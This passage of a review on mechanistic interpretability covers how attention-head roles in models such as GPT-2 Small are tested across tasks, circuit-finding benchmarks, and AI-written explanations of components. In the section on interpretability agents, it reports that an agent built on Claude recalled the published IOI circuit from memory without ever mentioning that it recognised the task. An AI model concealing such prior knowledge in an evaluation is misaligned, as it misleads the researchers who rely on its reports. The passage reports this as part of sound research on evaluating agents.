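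| Task | Copying a colour instead of a name | The label is too narrow |
| Ordinary text | Any passage where the component is active | The label covers only a small part of what the component does |

With ordinary text, a researcher can find the places where a head has a strong effect and count how many of them fit the head's label. A purpose-built task such as IOI does not allow this, though it can show whether head 9.6 copies names where it should. Suppose a head labeled as copying names noticeably changes the model's prediction at 1,000 places in a sample of ordinary text and copies a name at 300 of them. The label then covers 30% of the head's important activity, even if the head never fails on IOI.

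Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, show why several kinds of change are necessary. They looked for heads that help a model interpret ambiguous nouns, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the very small model Pythia-14M, one head's average attention from the noun to the adjective that determined its meaning was 0.76. The head also passed a first control by attending more to these adjectives than to preceding words in general.

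But the adjective always came directly before the noun. When Rivière and Trott inserted words between them, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of", though another head in the same layer still attended to the adjective. Neither head helped much when a verb determined the noun's meaning, as in "He swung the bat". Mostly different heads attended to the verb in those sentences. The larger Pythia-410M had several heads that attended to the word that determined the noun's meaning in all these conditions.

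Those more general heads mattered less. Rivière and Trott ablated the best candidates in each model and compared the result with ablating control heads from the same layers. They measured how well distances between the model's vectors predicted people's judgments of whether two uses of a word were related. Ablating the candidates clearly hurt these predictions in Pythia-14M. In Pythia-410M the effect was about a thirtieth as large, and in the model's best layer it was no different from that of ablating the control heads. Other heads probably do similar work in the larger model. So an attention pattern can be stable across prompts even when the model barely depends on the head that produces it.

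### Heads that keep their role

The best evidence that heads keep the same role across tasks comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. In their second task, the model reads a list of objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the pencil's colour. GPT-2 Small does this badly, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, after confirming that it has a similar IOI circuit.

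They then compared the most important 2% of heads at each stage of the two circuits. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 were in both, a Jaccard index of 0.78. The shared heads include those that detect a repeated word and those that copy the answer. The circuits use the repetition differently. On IOI, a repeated name is the wrong answer, and inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from it. In the colour task, the repeated word "pencil" identifies the object being asked about, and three other heads steer the copying heads towards its colour.

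The copying heads in GPT-2 Medium therefore copy colours as well as names, so "name mover" is too narrow a label for them. This is only indirect evidence about head 9.6, which is in a different model, but it makes "copies the token it attends to" a more plausible description of that head too.

GPT-2 Medium always predicted one of the three colours on the table, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and slightly hurt performance. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

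This number needs careful interpretation because the researchers had to specify the wrong colours when they changed the heads. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so changing that head alone was almost guaranteed to improve accuracy, which rose to 78.1%. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative. Changing only those heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, as the account of the IOI circuit predicts. The inhibition heads therefore affect the copying heads in much the same way on both tasks.

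*Copy Suppression* tests on ordinary text whether head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small suppresses predictions of repeated words. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers the score for "love" as the next word, which makes "war" more likely.

The study used OpenWebText, an open copy of the kind of web text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. To measure how much of the head's effect the role explains, the researchers compared two interventions:

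1. Replace the head's whole direct contribution to the output with its average. Call the resulting KL divergence from the model's normal predictions D_removed.
2. Keep only the part that matches the role. At each position, this means contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts will come next, and only insofar as they lower those tokens' own scores. Call the divergence D_kept.

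effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

If removing the head gave a divergence of 0.010 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.0023, that role would explain 77% of the effect. The measured result was 76.9% overall and 88.1% for the 1% of predictions that removing the head affected most.

This is much stronger evidence than success on a single task, because the text was not chosen to suit the label. But nearly a quarter of the effect doesn't fit the description. The test also uses the head's real attention weights, so passing it doesn't depend on predicting when or how strongly the head will act. *Copy Suppression* acknowledges that this part remains unexplained.

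The broader role also accounts for some of the compensation seen on IOI. When researchers remove the name movers, the two negative heads have less of a prediction to suppress, so they lower the right answer's score by less. According to the study, these two heads account for 39% of the compensation.

### Prompts on which the IOI algorithm should fail

Wang and colleagues summarised the IOI circuit as an algorithm that finds the names in the prompt, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. This suggests that repeating the right name too would confuse the model. When they repeated it, the average logit difference between the right and wrong names fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name had the higher logit on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. Mentioning the wrong name a third time did not hurt the model's performance.

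The drop supports the idea that the model relies on repetition. But the model still preferred the right name on most prompts, which the algorithm can't explain. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) therefore tested the circuit as well as the model, adding sentences such as "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to".

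| Prompts | Logit difference, model | Logit difference, original circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Right name twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Right name three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the full model on prompts where it should have failed. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a route into the duplicate token heads, so ablating everything outside the circuit in effect singled out "John" as the name to suppress, even though "Mary" was also repeated. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John".

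Restoring the missing routes added 10 connections to the original 110 when the right name appeared twice and 20 when it appeared three times. The new circuits used the same 26 heads and reached about 77% of the model's logit difference. A search through the model's other heads found no important additions.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is true of its heads but not of its algorithm. The label "S-inhibition" is too specific, since these heads can suppress attention to either name if it is repeated. A label such as "suppresses attention to repeated names" fits both kinds of prompt, but it doesn't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Head 2.2 may help explain this, since it attends more to whichever name came first, and the model does better when the right name comes first.

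Simplified versions of a model can fail in a similar way. Friedman and colleagues (2024), cited in Quirke's *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), found that such versions, including some built with SVD, can match the original on familiar data but diverge from it on unfamiliar data. The masked model of Ahmad and colleagues is also a simplification built with SVD, so its accuracy on IOI prompts is weak evidence that the same directions would be enough for other text. Even a new template can matter, as the two groups of subject-verb circuits described earlier showed.

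### Heads that help on one task and hurt on another

Some heads contribute to the right answer on one task and work against it on another. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who led the IOI study) examines heads related to function vectors, which are activations that represent a task. If a researcher extracts a function vector from examples of antonyms and adds it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the model may start to produce antonyms.

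In the main experiments, three Pythia models saw four pairs of numbers labelled A or B and had to label a fifth pair by the same rule, such as "A if the sum is above 7". Two families of rules gave six combinations of model and task. Some heads supported the right label ("writers" in the study) and others opposed it ("cancellers"). Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Accuracy before the removal was only 55–61%, and guessing gives about 50%.

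In Pythia-410M, on one family of rules, removing the writer heads lowered the log-odds of the right label by 0.25, and removing the canceller heads raised them by 0.29. Removing both groups together barely changed the log-odds, so a researcher who ran only that test would have concluded that all these heads were irrelevant.

On antonyms, removing the same cancellers lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, so they seem to have helped on that task. On questions about capital cities, they still worked against the right answer. The antonym result is weaker evidence because the study didn't compare the right answer with alternatives, and removing the cancellers might have lowered the logits of many words by the same amount.

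A head can perform the same operation on two tasks but help on one and hurt on the other. For example, copy suppression by head 10.7 hurts the right answer on IOI and helps it after "All's fair in love and". A label that describes the operation can therefore hold on both tasks, even though a label that describes whether the head helps would change. Wang does not identify the operation that the cancellers perform, so we can't tell from the results whether that operation changes.

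In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (October 2026), Mohapatra and Bassett controlled the information in the prompt more tightly. Each prompt described a network of points A, B and C and stated which of the links A→B, B→C and A→C it contained. One question was whether there was a path from A through B to C, and another was whether there was a direct link from A to C. Only the question changed, so any difference in the heads' behaviour had to come from the task.

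One experiment measured the first head's influence on selected later heads by shifting its output and recording their responses. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question more than doubled the first head's influence on the third, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 on the experiment's scale. Its influence on the second head went from −0.0145 to 0.0010, close to zero.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they then changed the task without changing the prompt. The prompt asked about one fact, but adding a vector to early activations made the model answer about another. This switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts led to different answers, while random changes to activations left the answers unchanged. The selected heads also switched to the new fact. For the last of these heads, the share of its response that came from the newly relevant fact rose by 97 percentage points in Gemma and 92 in Qwen.

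A label such as "responds to the first fact" would clearly fail this test, but "responds to whichever fact the model is using" would fit the heads before and after the change. As with copy suppression, a role can look unstable because its description is too specific. The broader label still wouldn't show that each of these heads is important on its own. When Mohapatra and Bassett restored either of two selected heads to its original output, they recovered less than 2% of the change in the answer.

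### Quirke's four tests

The strictest test of whether a role holds elsewhere is to move the component's activation into another prompt and see whether the proposed function goes with it. Quirke treats this as the last of four tests, each of which answers a separate question:

| Property | Test | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the head | The behaviour depends on the head |
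| Decodability | Try to read the task from the head's activation with a simple classifier | The activation contains information about the task |
| Same-prompt repair | Ablate the head, then restore its normal activation | This activation can undo the damage on the same prompt |
| Cross-prompt transfer | Insert the activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation | The activation carries the computation |

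Quirke applied these tests to attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The most instructive case was Qwen2.5-7B adding or subtracting clock times.

Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making that answer about 6.5 times less likely. On other kinds of question, the drop was at most 0.486. A classifier could also read information about the task from the selected heads. Restoring the leading head's normal activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, compared with 6% when the activation was restored only over the answer. By the usual standards, this head appears to help determine which operation the model performs.

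Suppose one prompt asks for the time two hours after 3:00 and another asks for the time two hours before it. If the head carries "addition", inserting its activation from the first prompt into the second should shift the answer from 1:00 towards 5:00. On such prompts, the transfer raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as likely.

Quirke also ran a control, without which that result would look like success. The control inserted activations from prompts that asked for the same computation as the target but differed in other ways. Although these prompts contained no instruction to switch operations, inserting their activations raised the same log-probability by 1.338, which multiplies the probability by about 3.8. The transfer therefore changed the scores of many answers without carrying addition in particular. This is less surprising because the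 head is in the model's first layer, where the vectors still represent little more than individual tokens and their positions.

None of the heads Quirke tested passed the transfer test cleanly. In the main set of results, all eight heads or groups of heads that passed the repair test over the prompt failed to transfer. In some cases there was no effect, and in others the controls had similar effects. However, the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, each type had only 25 questions, and many of the transfer results lack confidence intervals.

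It is also unclear whether the method would have detected a portable computation if there had been one. Quirke ran two positive controls, which use cases where something should transfer:

- In Qwen, adding a known function vector to a prompt that did not specify the task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the same vector had no effect.
- Quirke trained three small transformers to add and subtract. One of them developed a compact signal for the operation, and changing this signal overrode the instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random change. The other two did not develop a strong signal, so they could not serve as a check.

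The first control shows that the method can supply a missing instruction, and the second shows that it can sometimes override an instruction in a toy model. Neither shows that changing an attention head in a large model can override the written prompt, which the main experiment required. Even if a head does carry "addition", other heads can still process "before" in the target prompt and outweigh that head's effect.

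Many role claims don't predict this kind of transfer. If head 9.6 copies the name it attends to, its output from a prompt about Anna should raise the score of "Anna" in another prompt, but that role doesn't imply that the output carries the whole procedure for finding an indirect object. A failed transfer is evidence against a role only if the role implies that the activation contains what is being transferred, and only if the method could have detected it.

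Quirke also found that some of the strongest singular directions in the heads' activations followed superficial features of the prompt, such as its format. Those directions came from an SVD of activations, while S7 comes from an SVD of weights, but it would be useful to check whether S7 follows such features too.

### Testing more tasks at lower cost

Every additional task multiplies the number of experiments, so testing on many tasks is practical only if most experiments take little compute. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) used an approximation to decide which experiments were worth running. They studied translations that depend on earlier sentences. For example, the German translation of "it" can be "er", "sie" or "es", depending on what "it" refers to.

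The full experiment forces one head to put 99% of its attention on a chosen word, such as the noun that "it" refers to, and measures whether the model selects the correct translation more often. Doing this for every head and every pair of related words takes thousands of runs, even for a small model. Maka and colleagues instead used gradients to estimate the effect of slightly increasing each attention weight, which covers all the heads at once. They then ran the full experiment mainly on the 3% of cases with the highest estimates, which reduced the computation by more than 96%.

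The savings let the researchers cover what they call 50 phenomena, which are combinations of four models, four target languages and four types of problem, such as gender and formality. These combinations are therefore less varied than 50 unrelated phenomena would be. Some heads improved translations when forced to attend to several kinds of related word, across languages and types of problem. Others already attended strongly to a related word, but changing that attention made no clear difference. In two such cases, accuracy hardly changed even when the researchers reduced the attention to 1%.

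The method also worked reasonably well on IOI in another model, EuroLLM 1.7B, where the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.67. However, it favours heads that could help if they attended more to some word. The model may not rely on these heads now, and a head that already does its job perfectly would have no room to improve. For a test of existing roles, the shortlist should also include heads with large estimated losses when attention is reduced.

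### A suite for S7 of head 9.6

The claim that S7 separates entities from actions has implications far beyond IOI, and testing them would take few resources. The querying token and the attended token each supply their own factor in S7's contribution, so a researcher can test the two factors separately.

For the attended token, the most important examples are those in which meaning and grammar disagree. The table shows what three possible labels predict, assuming a querying token for which entities score high, as they do on IOI prompts:

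| Attended word | Entities versus actions | Nouns versus verbs | The word's most common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "knife" in "The knife was old" | High | High | High |
| "departure" in "The departure was late" | Low | High | High |
| "walk" in "The walk was long" | Low | High | Same as in the next row |
| "walk" in "They walk home" | Low | Low | Same as in the row above |
| "owns" in "Mary owns a boat" | No clear prediction | Low | Low |

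"Walk" is especially useful because the token is the same in both sentences. If its S7 score is high as a noun and low as a verb, the direction responds to part of speech. If both scores are low, and words like "departure" also score low, the result supports the original label.

Each row would need perhaps 100 different words in several sentence structures, with each kind of word appearing equally often near the beginning and the end. The entities should include people, places, objects and abstract things such as "justice", since a direction that only detects people's names would also do well on much of IOI. Varying how common the words are would also be sensible, given the earlier evidence that circuits for rare and common words contain different connections.

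A simple measure is the share of entity–action pairs in which the entity scores higher. A direction that doesn't distinguish entities from actions would give about 50%. On IOI, the averages and standard deviations that Ahmad and colleagues report imply a figure close to 100%. Before testing new examples, the researcher could set a threshold of at least 90% for every group. The researcher should also run the same test on the head's other 63 directions for comparison.

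The researcher should test the querying token with a separate set of examples. IOI prompts usually end in "to", so nearly everything known about S7 concerns what the head attends to from that word. The new examples should include other uses of "to", as in "want to leave", as well as commas, articles, verbs and names as querying tokens. If the measured effect is close to zero, S7 has little effect there. If it has the opposite sign, S7 makes the head attend more to actions than to entities. The correct label might then be the much narrower "favours entities when the next word is likely to be a name".

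Two other tasks already contain suitable prompts. In the Greater-Than prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", "war" is a noun for an event. The gender pronoun prompts contain names but end in words like "isn't". Reporting S7's scores for all of these prompts, not just single examples, would be an easy improvement.

To test S7 on ordinary text, the researcher could adapt the method from *Copy Suppression*. They would first delete S7's contribution and measure how much the head's attention changes. They would then restore S7 in a simplified form, in which each word gets the average score for its group (entities, actions or everything else). The more of the original attention this recovers, the more the label explains. The researcher can repeat the procedure with nouns, verbs and other words as the groups.

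For example, suppose deleting S7 changes the attention pattern by a KL divergence of 0.10. If the change is 0.04 with the entity and action averages and 0.02 with the noun and verb averages, the labels explain 60% and 80% of the effect. The people who assign words to groups should not see the words' scores, and the comparison should use text that wasn't used to choose the labels. Much of that text will be punctuation, articles and word fragments, which neither label covers. If S7 mostly distinguishes among those, the comparison will correctly show that both labels explain little of the effect.

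Copying S7's score from one prompt to another would add little, because the attention formula already determines what happens when a verb receives a name's score. Running the deletion test described earlier on each task in the suite would be more useful, because S7 might rank words the same way everywhere but affect the model's answers only when the next word is a name.

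## Models with known mechanisms, and explanations written by AI

If one test supported the label for S7 and another contradicted it, nobody could look up which was right, because the true function of S7 is what the tests are meant to find. Researchers therefore also try their methods on known-answer models, which are networks they build or train so that they know the mechanism in advance. With these models they can count a method's mistakes, whereas with GPT-2 Small they can mostly only check whether different methods agree.

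### Turning a program into a network

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations match what attention heads and MLP layers can do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, give the example of a program that reads a sequence and reports, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x". The network needs two components for this. An MLP layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. A head in the next layer then averages the marks, which it can do by attending equally to the current position and all earlier ones:

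| Token | Mark from the MLP layer | Attention weights of the head | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |

The program determines what each component is for, so the correct labels are known. But compiled weights look quite different from trained ones, and a method might succeed or fail on them for reasons that don't apply to ordinary models.

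Gupta and colleagues deal with this in InterpBench, a collection of networks, by training a new transformer to follow the compiled one. The new network has to give correct answers. Interchange interventions on the circuit's components should also change its output as the program predicts, and components outside the circuit should contribute nothing. According to Khan and colleagues, the resulting weights and activations are close to those of naturally trained transformers.

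The drawback is that we can be slightly less certain how an InterpBench network works. The evidence that it follows its program is that it behaves correctly under interchange interventions, but the tiny XOR network described earlier did so for two different algorithms. InterpBench should be reliable about which components matter, but perhaps less so about how each one works.

### Counting false positives and misses

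Suppose a network has 100 connections, of which 10 belong to the known circuit, and a method selects 12:

| | In the known circuit | Not in it |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 8 | 4 |
| Not selected | 2 | 86 |

The method has four false positives and two misses. Its precision, the share of selected connections that belong to the circuit, is 8/12 or 67%. Its recall, the share of the circuit's connections that it found, is 8/10 or 80%. A stricter cutoff would usually raise precision and lower recall. To compare methods without choosing a cutoff, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a random connection from the circuit gets a higher score than a random connection from outside it. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

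Nobody can calculate these numbers for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, because there is no agreed list of the connections that belong to it. Known-answer models also complement the randomised networks described earlier. A good method should find the mechanism in a known-answer model and nothing of interest in a randomised network.

A method that does well on these networks can still fail on a language model, because the networks lack much of what makes language models hard to explain. The 84 InterpBench circuits that Khan and colleagues used have an average of 1.94 components each. Each component has one function, taken from one step in a short program, and training penalises contributions from anywhere else. This discourages most of the complications found in GPT-2 Small, such as backup heads, negative heads and heads with several roles, so success on these networks shows that a method works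 on simple mechanisms. Failure is usually more informative, because a method that can't find two components in a simple network is unlikely to find 26 in a more complicated one.

### MIB, a benchmark for finding mechanisms

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, study four ordinary language models (GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B) and one known-answer network, which they trained to do IOI with a known circuit. They use four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, a set of school science questions. Some models can't do every task. GPT-2 Small, for example, gets 92% of the IOI prompts right but only 6% of the colour questions, so it makes sense to study its mechanism only on IOI.

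The benchmark has two tracks. In the first, a method has to find the connections that matter for a task. Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes from the method's scores, ranging from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and measure the faithfulness of each:

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(model) − m(empty)]

Here m is the logit difference, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that matches the model has f = 1. The benchmark turns the ten values into two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. If a method leaves out the negative name movers and its circuit reaches f = 1.2, its CPR improves and its CMD gets worse. CPR therefore suits a researcher who wants to find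 the components that help, while CMD suits one who wants to explain everything the model does on the task.

The table gives some of the IOI results. The last column is for the known-answer network.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 Small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged between inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
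| EAP-IG, gradients averaged between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Attribution to whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Across tasks and models, the first version of EAP-IG did best on average. Plain EAP, learned masks and the other version of EAP-IG were competitive. Methods that select whole components did badly because including a component brings in all its outgoing connections. Patching in activations from altered prompts produced better circuits than patching in average activations, which is not surprising, since the benchmark also evaluates circuits with altered prompts.

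Exact patching has the strangest results. It came first on GPT-2 Small, but on Qwen and the known circuit it did far worse than EAP, which only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and that it measures each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many change together. Neither reason obviously explains its AUROC of 0.28 on the known circuit, which means that connections outside the circuit usually scored higher than those inside it. The measure is noisy, since random scores averaged 0.44 over three attempts instead of the expected 0.5, and a single circuit in a single network is weak evidence for ranking methods.

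CMD is also a poor guide to whether a method can find circuits small enough for people to explain. The area gives every percentage point of circuit size the same weight, so circuits with less than 1% of the connections account for only about a hundredth of the range. In GPT-2 Small, 1% is about 325 connections. Random circuits score 0.75, which is what a method would get if its circuits did nothing until they contained the whole model.

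In the second track, a method has to find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, except on IOI, where it is the error in predicting the logits. For the position variable on the colour questions, Gemma-2 gave these accuracies, averaged over layers:

| What the researchers swapped | Accuracy |
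|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 79% |
| Selected neurons | 56% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 48% |
| The whole activation vector | 43% |

DAS did best overall, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than single neurons. Mueller and colleagues see the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress in the field. But DAS has an advantage because it adjusts its directions to maximise the same accuracy that the benchmark measures. Separate test data, including a private set with new names for IOI, makes it harder to succeed by memorising, but it doesn't rule out the problem that Makelov and colleagues found, where an optimised direction works by switching on an unused pathway.

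In the addition task, Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one, as in 17 + 25. In Gemma-2, every method performed at about chance level. Because nobody knows how Gemma-2 adds numbers, the methods may have failed to find the variable, or the model may add in some other way. Testing the methods on a model known to carry the one would distinguish between these explanations.

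### Scoring a written explanation

MIB is about where a mechanism is. Saying what each part does is a separate job, and researchers did it by hand for a long time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe early work in the field as largely a matter of examining individual neurons and reporting qualitative findings. The usual way to automate this has three steps:

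1. Show a language model text on which a component is active, and ask for a short explanation.
2. Give the explanation to another language model, or another copy of the same one, and ask it to predict the component's activations on new text.
3. Score how well the predictions match the real activations, for example by their correlation.

Here is an invented neuron with two possible explanations:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "names of months" | Predicted from "the word 'may' in any sense" |
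|---|---|---|---|
| In | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| May | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| she | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| may | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.67** | **1.00** |

Both explanations would score 1.00 on a sentence like "We met in May". The score can distinguish between explanations only if they make different predictions about the test text.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI made this procedure well known in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Many of the explanations fitted poorly. Huang and colleagues then tested the explanations more strictly, including by intervening on the neurons, and found that even high-scoring explanations could fail. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models that write the explanations have improved greatly. But the gap that Huang and colleagues found remains, because the score measures how well an explanation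 predicts when a neuron is active, which need not reveal what the neuron does to the output.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output both when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John, so someone who read only that description would see two unrelated topics.

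Newer work uses a wider range of checks. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, had agents write descriptions of neurons and evaluated the descriptions by detection, by simulating activations and by synthesising new inputs. Synthesising inputs also helps because text written to fit a description can include cases missing from the original examples.

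### Labelling singular directions automatically

Cho and colleagues used a procedure of this kind to produce their September 2026 labels for Llama 3.2-1B. The model has 512 attention heads, and each head's top three directions have separate vectors for the querying token, the attended token and the input to the OV matrix. That makes 4,608 vectors, compared with three directions labelled by hand in head 9.6.

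They scored each label by how well it predicted which pieces of text activated the vector. The score, F1, combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and random predictions would get 0.143. These are some of the examples they chose to present:

| Head | Token | Label, shortened | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.11 | Querying | Years or numbers in historical contexts | 0.96 |
| 2.11 | Attended | "Pre" and "post" in legal contexts | 1.00 |
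| 6.29 | Querying | Pronouns that refer to people | 0.93 |
| 6.29 | Attended | The word "he" | 1.00 |
| 11.25 | Querying | "From" followed by a place | 0.85 |
| 11.25 | Attended | "Inc", file extensions, abbreviations like NY | 0.67 |

This improves on the label for S7 of head 9.6 in one respect, because that label leaves out the querying token. The procedure also treats every head the same way, so nobody can pick only the heads that look interesting.

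Labeling only the top three directions is a serious restriction, though. In head 9.6, the same rule would have covered S1 but missed S7 and S28. A direction's singular value is a poor guide to how much the head uses it, so the most important directions may be left unlabeled. Labeling more directions would be an easy fix, since each label now takes little effort to produce.

The harder problem is that a high F1 is evidence only about activity. Cho and colleagues argue that their directions matter because they come from the head's own weights, but they report deleting directions only in selected cases, such as the festival direction. Nearly all the labels are therefore supported only by evidence about activity. A label is verified only when researchers have changed the component, seen the effect that the label predicts, and checked that other plausible labels do not predict the same effect.

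Cho and colleagues also tried comparing heads without naming them. They represented each head as a point in a space, using its leading singular vectors, so that similar heads should lie close together. The distance between two heads was only slightly related to how much their attention patterns differed. They suggest that heads in different layers may read differently arranged inputs, which would make their vectors hard to compare.

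### Agents that run their own experiments

Language model agents can inspect a component, propose a role for it, write the code for an ablation or patching experiment, and revise the role if the result doesn't fit. In principle, this makes even verified labels easy to produce, but it also leaves people to judge far more explanations than they could check themselves.

The obvious way to judge an agent is to compare its explanation of a circuit with one that people have already worked out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) did this with six circuits, including those for IOI and Greater-Than. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and see which tokens an activation promoted. It ran about 14 experiments for each component. GPT-5 then tried to match each of the agent's explanations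 to one from the published study of that circuit.

The agent seemed to do fairly well, but so did a simpler system that wrote its explanation in one go from a fixed set of results, without designing any experiments. Haklay and colleagues looked more closely and found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

Some of the published labels were doubtful. An earlier study had called head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the agent did not consistently find that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 passages from the Pile, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent that described the head correctly would have lost marks for disagreeing with the published label.

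Claude could also describe the IOI circuit from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked it to list the circuit's heads without running experiments, it listed the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads exactly as Wang and colleagues had published them. It also listed the three correct duplicate token heads, along with two incorrect ones. During the actual analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations mostly avoided the published terms, so readers would have had little reason to suspect prior knowledge of the circuit.

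To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy on IOI dropped substantially once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent was using its experiments to some extent. Smaller proportions had hardly any effect, either because the original pattern was still recognisable or because the agent relied on memory instead.

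### Grading groups of heads without human labels

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. For each pair of heads, they swapped the QK parts and the OV parts separately and measured how far the predictions moved:

distance = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. A good grouping should put heads together when the distances between them are small. The silhouette score measures this for each head as (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to other heads in its group and b is the average distance to heads in the nearest other group. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the score is 0.67. A negative score means the head is closer, on average, to another group than to its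 own.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average run | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 Small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours, GPT-2 Medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes, Llama-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups beat random ones on all five circuits, which gives some independent support for the classes of heads in the IOI study. But 0.21 is far from 1, so the groups are loose. The agent's groups fell between the published and random ones on average, and varied a lot from run to run.

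The measure has three limitations. Two heads that have no effect on the output for a prompt are perfectly interchangeable, so a pair of inactive backup heads could appear to share a role. Heads in different layers may do the same job but not be interchangeable, because each has learned to process the activations of its own layer. The score also depends only on how the heads are grouped, so exchanging the descriptions of the name movers and the induction heads would not change it. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept, which seems right.

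### Testing agents on circuits with known roles

Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench, released in 2026, from InterpBench to avoid testing agents on circuits with published answers. They identified the roles of 163 components in 84 circuits by tracing each component back to the program. They left out InterpBench's two IOI networks because agents might remember that circuit. The agent gets the circuit and five input-output examples, and has up to three attempts at a hypothesis for each component. It then assigns the component to one of five categories, such as "indicator" for the MLP layer that marks each "x" and "aggregator" for the head that averages the marks. Finally, it writes a description and works out what the whole network does.

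| Language model | Category correct | Description score | Task correct | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

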